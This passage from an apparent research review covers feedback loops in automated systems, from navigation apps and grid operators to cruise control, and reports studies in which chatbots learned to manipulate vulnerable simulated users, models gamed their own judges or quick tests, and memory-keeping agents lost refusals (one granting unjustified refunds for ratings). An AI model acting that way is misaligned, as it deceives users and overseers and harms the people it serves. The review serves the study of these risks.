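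Cornacchia and colleagues raised the adoption rate from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and ran each setting ten times, with a different random selection of cars following the advice. The simulator gave the other cars an imperfect version of the fastest route by multiplying the expected travel time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing a route. The researchers then measured route diversity, the number of road segments used by at least one car, and estimated CO2 emissions from each car's speed and acceleration.

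At low adoption rates, diversity rose by about 1 percent at most. It fell below its starting level between 25 and 50 percent adoption, depending on the city and service, and kept falling as adoption increased. The table shows the changes relative to a city where nobody follows the advice, with ranges covering the different services.

| City | Route diversity at full adoption | CO2 in light traffic at full adoption | CO2 in heavy traffic |
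|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | down 11.8 to 14.3% | down 2.2 to 5% | Largest saving at 70 to 80% adoption, smaller beyond that |
| Milan | down 3.8 to 6.9% | down 6.6 to 11.1% | Google Maps and TomTom save 19 to 22% at full adoption; savings from Mapbox and Bing Maps peak at about 12%, at 60 to 70% adoption |
| Rome | down 9.7 to 14.3% | from 3.7% down to 2.4% up | Savings peak at 20 to 70% adoption; four of the six options eventually increase emissions |

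In heavy traffic, Rome had the worst results. Emissions there were lowest at 20 percent adoption for Bing Maps, 40 percent for Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom's fastest route, and 70 percent for TomTom's eco-friendly route. These rates cut emissions by an average of only 3.3 percent. At higher adoption rates, emissions rose above the level with no navigation, by 9.1 percent for Bing Maps, 4.6 percent for Mapbox, 2.2 percent for Google Maps and 0.5 percent for TomTom's fastest route.

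Results differ between the cities partly because the services move traffic to different kinds of road. In Florence, the services sent more cars to a main road that had been moderately busy, and the savings stopped growing as it filled up. In Milan, they used several major roads that had been fairly quiet, while in Rome they added cars to a few that were already crowded. A city planner can't use Milan's results as a guide to Rome, even for the same service in the same year.

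Concentrating traffic on fewer roads does not always increase emissions. Cornacchia and colleagues tested this on an artificial ten-by-ten grid of identical streets. When all cars shared the same starting point and destination, higher adoption reduced route diversity, but emissions kept falling. When two streams of cars crossed in the middle of the grid, the savings levelled off, as in the real cities. The harm seems to come from many individually fast routes meeting at the same junctions. This would also explain why the eco-friendly option followed the same general pattern as the others, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not save any once thousands of cars take it.

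Some of the fall in diversity follows from the design of the comparison, because the simulator adds random variation only to cars without advice and removes it as they switch to a service. The results were similar when the researchers used more or less randomness, so the pattern does not depend on a precise assumption about how badly people choose routes. The size of the savings is less certain, since drivers who choose worse routes have more to gain from advice.

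Some residents would be exposed to more emissions even where the total fell. Motorways and other major roads make up about 6 percent of the network. As adoption of TomTom's fastest route or another service went from none to full, these roads' share of emissions rose from 18 to 36 percent in Florence, from 10 to 26 percent in Milan, and from 26 to 34 percent in Rome.

### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

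A team led by Google researchers had earlier used the same simulator and found that Google Maps users in Salt Lake City saved, on average, 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their CO2 emissions (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*). Among users whose route changed because of the advice, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 percent.

The simulation covered a day in December 2020 from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with up to 137,000 trips an hour. In the first run, every car followed a route based on the location histories of people who had opted in to sharing them. In the second, a random selection of cars took the fastest available route instead. The number of these cars matched the number of requests for directions that Google Maps had received.

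The Salt Lake City results do not contradict the Italian ones. The city was simulated at only one adoption level and in light pandemic traffic, conditions in which the Italian simulations mostly found savings too. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once congestion returned. They may be right for the adoption rate of the time, but in heavy traffic the savings in the Italian simulations disappeared as more drivers followed the advice.

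The two studies also count different cars. Cornacchia and colleagues average emissions over every car in the city. The Salt Lake City figures cover only the cars that followed Google's advice, so they would not include any delay those cars caused other drivers, an effect known as interference. If 10,000 drivers each save a minute by taking a road where 20,000 others each lose a minute, an average over the first group would show a benefit even though the 30,000 drivers lost time on average.

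The simulated travel times also differed from those of real trips, with a typical error of 17 percent of the average trip time in quiet hours and 25 percent at the busiest time. Both errors are much larger than the 6.5 percent saving. Some of the error cancels out because the same simulator produced both sets of trips, but an error in how it models congestion would not, since the advice changes where the congestion is. Some drivers in the first run may also have been using navigation already, which would make the estimated saving too small.

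The Google study includes a short feedback loop. Every ten minutes, the simulator updated the travel time on each road and used these times to choose routes for departing cars, so congestion on a road could divert cars that left later. It did not redirect cars already on their way.

### Grid operators with a wider range of options

The devices and drivers in these models differ only in whether they follow a signal. The companies that run a power grid may also differ in what their AI systems let them do. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, simulates a grid where some operators have AI and others do not.

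The simulation is a game between two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much electricity to produce, and load aggregators decide how much to take on behalf of consumers. Each operator tries to maximise its own payoff, which includes a large penalty if total production and consumption do not match. At each step, the program randomly selects one operator to change its decision, while random network faults leave some operators unable to act. The selected operator usually picks a good option but occasionally a bad one. The simulation tracks social welfare, which combines the benefits of consumption, the costs of production and the penalty for a mismatch.

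Tapia and colleagues gave the AI-enabled operators one advantage at a time:

- *More options and information*: they could evaluate every possible decision, while the others could evaluate only decisions close to their current one.
- *Speed*: they got more frequent chances to change their decision.
- *Reliability*: they were half as likely to lose their network connection.
- *Better choices*: they were more likely to pick the best option available to them.

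For each advantage, the study increased the number of AI-enabled operators in stages, from one to about a dozen of each kind, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each stage. Only the wider range of options caused welfare to decline as adoption rose; speed, reliability and better choices did not. When a few operators had the wider range of options, welfare rose slowly and steadily to its highest level, and with a moderate number it reached that level faster. As the number increased further, more runs fell from the highest level towards a much worse equilibrium.

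Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the mistakes. An operator that can choose from the full range occasionally makes a very large change in the wrong direction. The next operator may be unable to correct it because that operator is the wrong kind, has reached its own limits, or makes a mistake too. An operator without AI can move only a little at a time, so its mistakes are small and others can easily make up for them. These operators slow the effects of bad decisions.

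A popular article from RAND gives a different explanation, in which operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected moves of the others. If that is right, giving them AI would help, but if they act as a buffer, it would remove that buffer. The simulation fits the buffer explanation better, since its operators do not try to understand each other.

In another test, the researchers restricted each AI-enabled operator to decisions close to its current one. Welfare in the model then settled at a stable level that was far better than the bad equilibrium but clearly worse than the level reached with a few unrestricted AI-enabled operators. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider limit might give a better result.

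It is too early to apply these results to real grids. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, tests a single decision algorithm, and does not fully reproduce the results of the 2020 model on which it is based. In that model, every operator could already choose from the full range. The paper's version of it showed the same falls to a worse equilibrium, from which no run recovered, so the finding may be less about AI than about the benefits of small steps. The main tests added one advantage at a time, so they do not show whether an AI system with both more options and fewer mistakes would cause the same decline. The paper's model also omits overloaded power lines and spreading failures, so its worse equilibrium represents a loss of efficiency, not a blackout.

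### From simulated drivers to real ones

Simulations are well suited to finding thresholds and explaining what causes them. Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers can restart a simulation from identical conditions and change one setting at a time. This made it possible, in the artificial street grid, to separate the effect of using fewer roads from the effect of crossing traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that a navigation company experimenting on real roads would observe only its own users and could not repeat the same morning, because accidents, roadworks and demand would change.

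Pedreschi and colleagues also warn that a simulation's assumptions can rule out unexpected results. One such assumption is that a car given a route follows it to the end. Real drivers may miss a turn, or distrust the advice and stay on the road they know. The 40 percent threshold for Google Maps in Rome is therefore the share of cars that follow the advice. If only half of the people with the app did so, 80 percent of drivers would need to have it to reach the threshold.

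The Italian simulations also keep the list of trips fixed. Real commuters who face a new traffic jam every morning may leave earlier, take a train or work from home. Others may learn a detour from the app and keep using it after they stop asking for directions. Such changes could reduce the congestion or move it to another hour, but the simulations cannot represent them.

The advice in the Italian study doesn't adapt either. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic, and a jam in the simulation could not change the advice to later drivers. They call their setting non-dynamic and think a continuing loop could worsen the concentration, which would make their results an underestimate. But a continuing loop could also reduce it, if live data sent later cars away from crowded roads soon enough to avoid overshooting. To find out which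 happens in a particular city, researchers would need to know how many drivers follow the advice and how soon it changes after a jam begins.

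## Learning systems that score better by changing what they are scored on

The water heaters and navigation services in those simulations follow fixed rules, and the harm they do comes from how many of them act and when. A system that learns from a score may instead cause a change because the change raises its score. Suppose a news site trains a recommender to predict which article each reader will click, and judges it by its accuracy over a year. The recommender can raise its accuracy by learning to predict better, or by steering readers towards the same kind of story every day.

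Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be desirable. For example, an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer, which changes its own data as its designers hoped. The news site's shift is a problem because it raises the score without giving readers better recommendations.

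Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, see a general risk in specifying what a system should achieve and letting training find a way to achieve it. If the system's score depends on people, one way to raise it is to change the people. This argument makes three claims: the incentive exists, training makes a system act on it, and deployed systems do so. Each needs its own evidence, because an incentive can exist without affecting training. For example, a model could get a perfect test score by memorising the answers, but it can't learn to do so if the developer keeps the test out of its training data.

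### How the training method exposes the incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests to find out which training methods lead a system to act on such an incentive. In one, a program predicts two random numbers each round, each averaging zero. It is scored on squared error, so zero is the best prediction for both unless the program uses a loophole. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always predicting zero for both then gives an average error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

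Ordinary training almost never found the loophole, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, and predicting 0.5 increases that error. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent. A program that happens to predict above 0.5 gets an easier task, scores better and is less likely to be replaced. Large populations often ended up using the loophole, although the error measure had not changed.

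The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set training to count only the current round, in which defecting always scores higher, so cooperation is a sign that training is rewarding later effects. Population-based training produced cooperation here too.

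Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, did the same even without a population. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the program's current and previous actions. A program that is cooperating has usually just cooperated, so its records mostly show cooperation earning 0. When it is defecting, they mostly show defection earning −0.5. Its estimates of the two actions' values can therefore be nearly equal, even though defecting would earn a higher reward in any single round.

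The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each program to a different copy of the environment every round, so the benefit of a manipulative move goes to whichever program arrives next. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although a small population with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers used the service more if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training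 only when the recommender was more than 60 percent accurate, and caused less drift below that level. A developer who tested only an early, weak version might therefore miss the extra drift.

Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their results are not evidence of how easily real readers change. But they show that changing the training method can increase the drift while the score stays the same.

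### Initial, final and current preferences

A developer might try to remove the incentive by writing a score that counts what people really want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is difficult when the system can influence what people want. In its main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. Showing them to him twice would therefore score −200 by his current preferences and +200 by a believer's, while doing nothing would score 0.

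| Preferences that count | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob's final preferences | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Bob's current preferences at each step | −100 | +100 | 0 |

The same two steps are bad, good or neutral, depending on which set of Bob's preferences is used to rate them. A third step raises the total under current preferences to +100, so a system that maximised that total would turn Bob into a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement work roughly this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

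Counting only final preferences permits almost any manipulation that the person ends up approving of. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which a person rates an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters the reader or hides information may get a higher rating because of its effect on the reader.

Scoring the system on Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the policy that scores best is to keep him one, and to win him back if he begins to doubt. Updating the system with his latest preferences may not help, since a believer will ask for more of the same. A system that follows initial preferences can even make someone miserable. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and the system would push him into poetry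 and keep him there.

It may seem obvious that the sceptical Bob should decide because the story is about conspiracy theories, not because of the ratings. If the same ratings came from a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, many people would side with the final preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other stories. A formula that contains only the ratings therefore cannot be used to tell education from manipulation.

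The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each has drawbacks. One counts the preferences a person would have developed without the system, but it does not help people improve on that path, and it would still push Derek into poetry. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. The analysis assumes that designers know exactly how people's preferences change and how each version of a person would rate every action. Real designers would have to estimate both, which makes their problem harder.

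### Recommenders and chatbots trained on simulated people

The Bob example shows that an incentive to influence people can exist, but not that training will make a system act on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so the recommender could get more engagement from them.

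One study trained a recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over a longer period. It rated the users' choices separately by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
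|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards the tastes that were easiest to serve. Their final choices were worth almost nothing when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

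To apply such a penalty, a real company would have to predict how its users' preferences will change. The researchers trained a model to do this on 7,500 simulated histories. It ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the damage, giving the long-term one a score of 1.28 by initial preferences when the true score was −0.08. The researchers also say they chose a setting where long-term training would lead a recommender to act on the incentive, which would not happen in every real setting.

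Language models can learn to target the users who are most easily influenced. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with a vulnerable user.

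These experiments are good evidence that training can make a system act on the incentive, but much weaker evidence of how often that will happen, because the researchers also designed the simulated people in them.

### Shorter horizons

A common reply is that developers can remove the incentive by training systems only on immediate results. In the Bob example, showing him conspiracy theories once loses 100 points under his current preferences, and the gain comes later, so a system trained on single steps has no reason to do it. A system trained on results over a long period does. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the average score is higher after the change, influencing the person is the best policy over any sufficiently long period, because the loss happens once and the gain keeps accumulating.

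Short horizons help, but some kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A recommender trained on the next click will recommend it, while one trained over a longer period can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon also limits useful influence, such as teaching someone a difficult concept over several sessions.

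It is also hard to be sure that a horizon is short. The Q-learning program counted only immediate rewards, yet usually gave them up for later ones. A company could accidentally extend the horizon if it trains every version of a recommender on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version has the most users after three months. This selection works like population-based training, and it favours versions that have made their audience easier to please.

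Finally, a system can change people as a side effect even when its training gives it no incentive to. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender trained only on the next step also shifted users' preferences, though less than the long-term one did.

### Inflated scores without retraining

A language model can also raise its score without any change to its weights, because it receives its earlier outputs and the responses to them as new input. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite college application essays five times. A second copy of the same model scored each draft and suggested improvements. The researchers also hired 23 people to score the drafts by the same criteria, without showing anyone two drafts of the same essay.

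With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high even when the human scores fell for the last draft. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system improves its measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Human and model scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

Another copy of the model, which saw one draft at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores similar to the human ones, so the gap does not come from how the model scores essays in general. The exchange itself had raised the judge's scores, which means the writer was in effect changing its own judge. The gap was wider when both copies saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one, and it became statistically insignificant when one copy saw more of the history than the other. GPT-4 showed less of the effect, and the human scores for its essays were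 rising again by the end.

Those models are now several generations old, but the problem has persisted. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues of coding agents that repeatedly revise a program and test the result. The agents raised their scores on a quick test without improving real performance in 73.8 percent of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8 percent of attempts to improve algorithms. More realistic tests showed the difference, but an agent that works unattended may have only the quick test.

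### Agents that rewrite their own memory

The effect in the essay exchange lasts only as long as the exchange, but an agent that saves lessons from each task can carry a mistake into the next one. Such lessons can also spread between agents, because agents may share memories, procedures and tools, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026).

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes of this kind *misevolution*. They let a coding agent work through a standard set of programming tasks three times and save the strategies it found. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 percent with the saved strategies in its prompt. The share of requests it fully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The model's weights did not change. Because the comparison is with an empty memory, it does not show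 how much of the drop in refusals comes from the particular strategies and how much from adding a long block of coding advice to the prompt.

A simulated customer-service agent shows a clearer feedback loop. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and saved the experience. By round 60, it was treating refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety record collapsed. Each well-rated refund could strengthen the habit, which is amplifying feedback. Shao and colleagues tested the agent with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate, but a test at round 50 would have missed the problem.

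In a larger test of the same weakness, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. In more than 60 percent of cases, several of these models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the pattern that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. Without the past experiences, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. The researchers chose experiences that would expose the weakness, so the rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary work would produce such experiences.

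*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents doing household and web tasks, which are closer to ordinary work. The agents saved experiences only from harmless tasks, but the paper reports that they still became more likely to carry out harmful requests. Most of the change came early, and no model returned to its starting level. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. There was no sign of damping feedback, which would have brought the agents back towards their original behaviour.

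An agent's memory can also drift when the agent isn't trying to raise a score. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising distorts facts. A note that a customer "slightly prefers" morning deliveries might change to "prefers" and then to "insists on". An agent may also save a clumsy workaround and keep using it after a better method becomes available. The remedy in these cases is to check the notes against the original records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, cites a test in which agents in a constantly changing world kept their memories up to date well under 40 percent of the time.

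Agents that retrain their own weights can also weaken their safety training because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains, learning updates the same weights that hold it. When Shao and colleagues ran a self-training method for 200 steps, safety declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly as it did in the refund agent. Regular checks might catch a gradual decline in time, but a single bad memory can change an agent's behaviour between two checks.

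Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below its original 99.4 percent. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, also below its original level.

### Evidence from deployed systems

All these agents worked in laboratories, with invented customers or test tasks. It is harder to establish whether deployed systems raise their scores by changing people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Their 2024 paper gives flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommenders as documented examples of undesirable influence, and both fit the theory. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and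 colleagues, 2026) cites research that links recommenders trained for engagement to political polarisation.

Each of these examples has a simpler explanation. A chatbot that flatters people may only be satisfying a taste for flattery they already had. A recommender may polarise its users as a side effect that doesn't raise its score. People can also respond in ways that lower the score, such as leaving a site that bores them. To show that a deployed system acts on the incentive, researchers would need evidence that it changed its users, that the change raised its score, and that training favoured the change for that reason. A company could look for this evidence by giving one group of users a recommender trained over a short horizon and a similar group one trained over a long horizon, and later showing both groups the same neutral selection. If the long-horizon group's tastes had moved further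 towards whatever was easiest to serve, that would be much stronger evidence than a rise in engagement.

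## Experiments with automated control in traffic and buildings

Researchers can switch a cruise control or a cooling plant on and off and read the effect from a speedometer or an electricity meter, whereas it can take months to find out whether a recommender has changed its users' tastes. These experiments use real machines and often real drivers, so the results depend less on a simulator's assumptions.

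### Slow-downs that grow from car to car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the one in front. A sensor measures the gap and the other car's speed, and the system brakes or accelerates to restore the gap. In a line of such cars, each car reacts to the braking of the one ahead. The line has *string stability* if a disturbance does not grow as it passes backwards. Without string stability, light braking at the front can cause a jam far behind, even without an accident or roadworks.

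In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two carmakers over more than 1,200 miles. In each test, one car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the follower's behaviour and calculated whether a line of identical cars would be string stable. All seven systems were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances a driver can select.

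The researchers then had seven cars of the same model follow a lead vehicle in a line on a real road, all set to the shortest following distance. When the lead vehicle slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by about 25 mph. That took it below the 25 mph minimum for its cruise control, so the system disengaged and the driver took over.

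The slow-down grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, an average factor of 1.23 per car. If every car had amplified it by that factor, the successive slow-downs would have been 6, 7.4, 9, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 25 mph.

When the car ahead slowed by 6 mph, the first of these cars slowed by 7.4 mph, a difference that a driver testing it would probably not consider a problem. On an empty road, the effect would not appear at all. An engineer can detect the instability with one leader and one follower, but only by measuring the small overshoot and calculating its effect in a long line of cars. Even then, the estimate may be too low. The fitted model predicted that the last car in the line would slow to about 33 mph, but the real one fell below 25.

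### The price of a stable line

The model behind these calculations has two main parts. The car accelerates by *k*₁ for every metre by which the gap exceeds the desired gap, and by *k*₂ for every metre per second by which the car ahead is faster. The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the car travels in a set time, *T*. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, give a condition for string stability that, for cars that react without delay, comes down to:

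*k*₁*T*²/2 + *k*₂*T* > 1

In their example, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.5. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the left side is 0.52 and slow-downs can grow. With a gap of 3.2 seconds, it is 4.16 and slow-downs shrink. For the values fitted to the seven 2018 cars, the left side is between 0.15 and 0.45, so none of those cars was close to stability.

A longer gap would help, but a lane in which cars stay 3.2 seconds apart carries fewer than 1,125 cars an hour. A stronger response to speed differences would also help. At its shortest gap setting, the model of car used in the eight-vehicle test would have to respond about three and a half times as strongly as it does. But its fitted sensor delay was almost a second, and a strong response to a late reading can overshoot, as it did with the price-driven water heaters.

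String instability means that some disturbances grow, but not necessarily all. In the model without delay, slow swings in speed grow and quick ones die out, so a test with only brief taps on the brakes could miss the instability.

Gunter and colleagues found the same instability in a 2015 electric car as in the 2018 cars, and they cite similar results from 2003 and 2014. Carmakers can change their software, so these findings may not apply to every car on sale today. The findings also do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers amplify slow-downs too. If people amplified them by a factor of 1.3 per car, a system with a factor of 1.23 would be an improvement. Neither paper settles whether human drivers or cruise control systems amplify slow-downs more.

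### One controlled car on a ring road

An automated car can also damp the stop-and-go waves that human drivers create. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around, where a slow-down travels back to the driver who started it. A wave appeared within three minutes in every run, although nothing blocked the track.

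The researchers then changed how one car drove. It tried to hold the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap ahead grow when the car in front sped up and shrink when that car slowed. It covered the same distance with less braking, and the cars behind it had a smaller wave to react to.

| Who controlled the car's speed | Fuel use, all cars | Heavy braking | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
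| A program, at a target speed that the researchers set | down 42.5% | down 98.6% | up 14.1% |
| A trained human driver, at a target speed that an observer set | down 22.1% | down 76.2% | up 9.8% |
| A program that estimated the target from its own recent speed | down 28.1% | down 74.4% | down 2.5% |

These figures compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023), a review of research on traffic, crowds and other large groups, gives the result as 43 percent less fuel and 98 percent less heavy braking, which are the figures from the best of the three runs.

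That best result comes from 55 seconds of driving at a target of 7.5 metres per second. The researchers next raised the target by half a metre per second, to 8, which was faster than the traffic. The controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and having to brake, which brought the wave back. When they returned to 7.5 for 48 seconds, the wave faded again, but fuel use was only 32 percent below its level in the original wave, so the saving varied considerably even at the same setting.

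The evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement is strong. The other drivers and the track stayed the same, and the wave returned in both runs where the researchers ended the control. The size of the benefit on ordinary roads is harder to predict. Stern and colleagues told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, to keep them from smoothing the wave themselves. Drivers who normally leave more room would benefit less. The track also had a single lane, so nobody could move into the gap in front of the controlled car.

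### A hundred cars near Nashville

For five mornings in November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES sent 100 partly automated vehicles into rush-hour traffic on the I-24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. Nissan, General Motors and Toyota took part, and the team trained more than 150 drivers. According to Piccoli, the team tested several controllers in the vehicles, some based on equations and some on AI. The team expected its vehicles to make up 1 to 3 percent of the traffic. Cameras on roadside poles recorded the path of every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch, so the researchers could measure the effect on other drivers. In February 2023, Piccoli wrote that preliminary evidence showed a significant impact, but the team was still analysing the data.

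*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of the 100 vehicles, a Toyota that drove in the third of four lanes on the Wednesday morning. As the car met a traffic wave, the variance of speeds (the average squared distance from the mean speed) was 52 percent lower among vehicles in the 400 metres behind it than among those in the 1,400 metres ahead.

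The effect faded with distance. Over the first kilometre behind the car, variance was only 22 percent lower, and over 1,400 metres it was 5 percent higher. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, as human drivers recreated the wave. If slow traffic has a vehicle every 15 to 20 metres, 600 metres of one lane holds 30 to 40 vehicles, so keeping a whole lane smooth might take about one controlled car in 35, or 3 percent, at the upper end of what the team expected to achieve.

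This evidence is weaker than the ring road evidence because it comes from one car and one wave, and the traffic ahead of the car may have differed from the traffic behind it for other reasons. Hayat and colleagues partly address this by looking at the leftmost lane, where there was no controlled car and the wave travelled through the whole section. Their results cover speed but not fuel.

The Toyota's controller also had a feedback problem. Its radar sometimes failed to detect the car ahead, for example on a bend. If the controller simply assumed that this car was still driving at its last measured speed, and that speed was low, it would underestimate the speed of the traffic and drive too slowly. The gap would then grow too large for the radar to detect the car again, so the error would persist. The designers prevented this by making the controller gradually increase its estimate of the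 gap whenever the signal disappeared, so that it sped up until the radar detected a car. In an experiment with 100 vehicles, such a fault could make a car that was meant to prevent jams cause one.

### Simulated savings and real side effects

Larger claims about fuel savings on I-24 come from simulation. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller by trial and reward on recorded trips from that road. In simulated traffic with lane changes, where 4 percent of vehicles used the controller, average fuel economy rose by 6 to 15 percent, depending on the trip. The largest gain, 15.4 percent more miles per gallon, or about 13 percent less fuel per mile, came from the trip with the most stop-and-go driving. On that trip, the controller also reduced traffic flow by 5 percent.

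Drivers who change lanes can undo part of the benefit by moving into the gaps that controlled cars leave. On one trip, lane changes cut the improvement from 17 percent to 8 percent. The simulation also omits part of the feedback loop, because its first vehicle replays a recorded trip, and the same wave arrives from ahead whatever the controlled cars do. Lichtlé and colleagues say that the controller needs further field tests.

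The controller also receives average speeds from the road ahead, but these arrive about three minutes late. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) reports that stop-and-go waves move backwards at 10 to 20 kilometres an hour. A wave therefore moves 500 to 1,000 metres before the data reach the controller. On the trip with the most waves, without lane changes, removing this information reduced the improvement in fuel economy only from 20 to 17 percent, so most of the benefit came from responding to the car in front.

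Road operators can slow traffic without controlling any cars by changing the speed limit on electronic signs. Fewer vehicles then reach the back of a stop-and-go wave, which can let it dissolve. In a test published in 2010, Dutch researchers tried this on 14 kilometres of the A12 motorway, using an algorithm based on traffic theory rather than machine learning. It cleared some waves, but it also often switched on for other kinds of jam, and the sudden lower limit sometimes started new waves further back. He et al. think this may be the only real-world test of such a strategy for stop-and-go waves.

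A program that learns can also set speed limits. In their review, He and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal in which the program repeatedly tries out limits, adds the results to its data and retrains. Its developers tested it in simulation. He and colleagues warn that some traffic simulators may be too stable to reproduce the new waves that a lower limit can cause. If the program were trained in such a simulator, the harm that occurred on the A12 would never appear in its data, and its score would not penalise limits that cause it.

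### Cooling plants that learn from their own operation

A cooling plant is an easier place to let a program learn on real equipment, since one operator controls the whole plant and a poor decision usually only wastes some electricity or makes people less comfortable. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let a program run the plants that supply cold water to several university buildings and to a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked for Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Trane, which supplied the existing controllers.

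Every five minutes, the program read 50 values, such as temperatures and water flows, and chose 12 settings, including which machines to run. It made each choice in steps:

1. It generated 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits.
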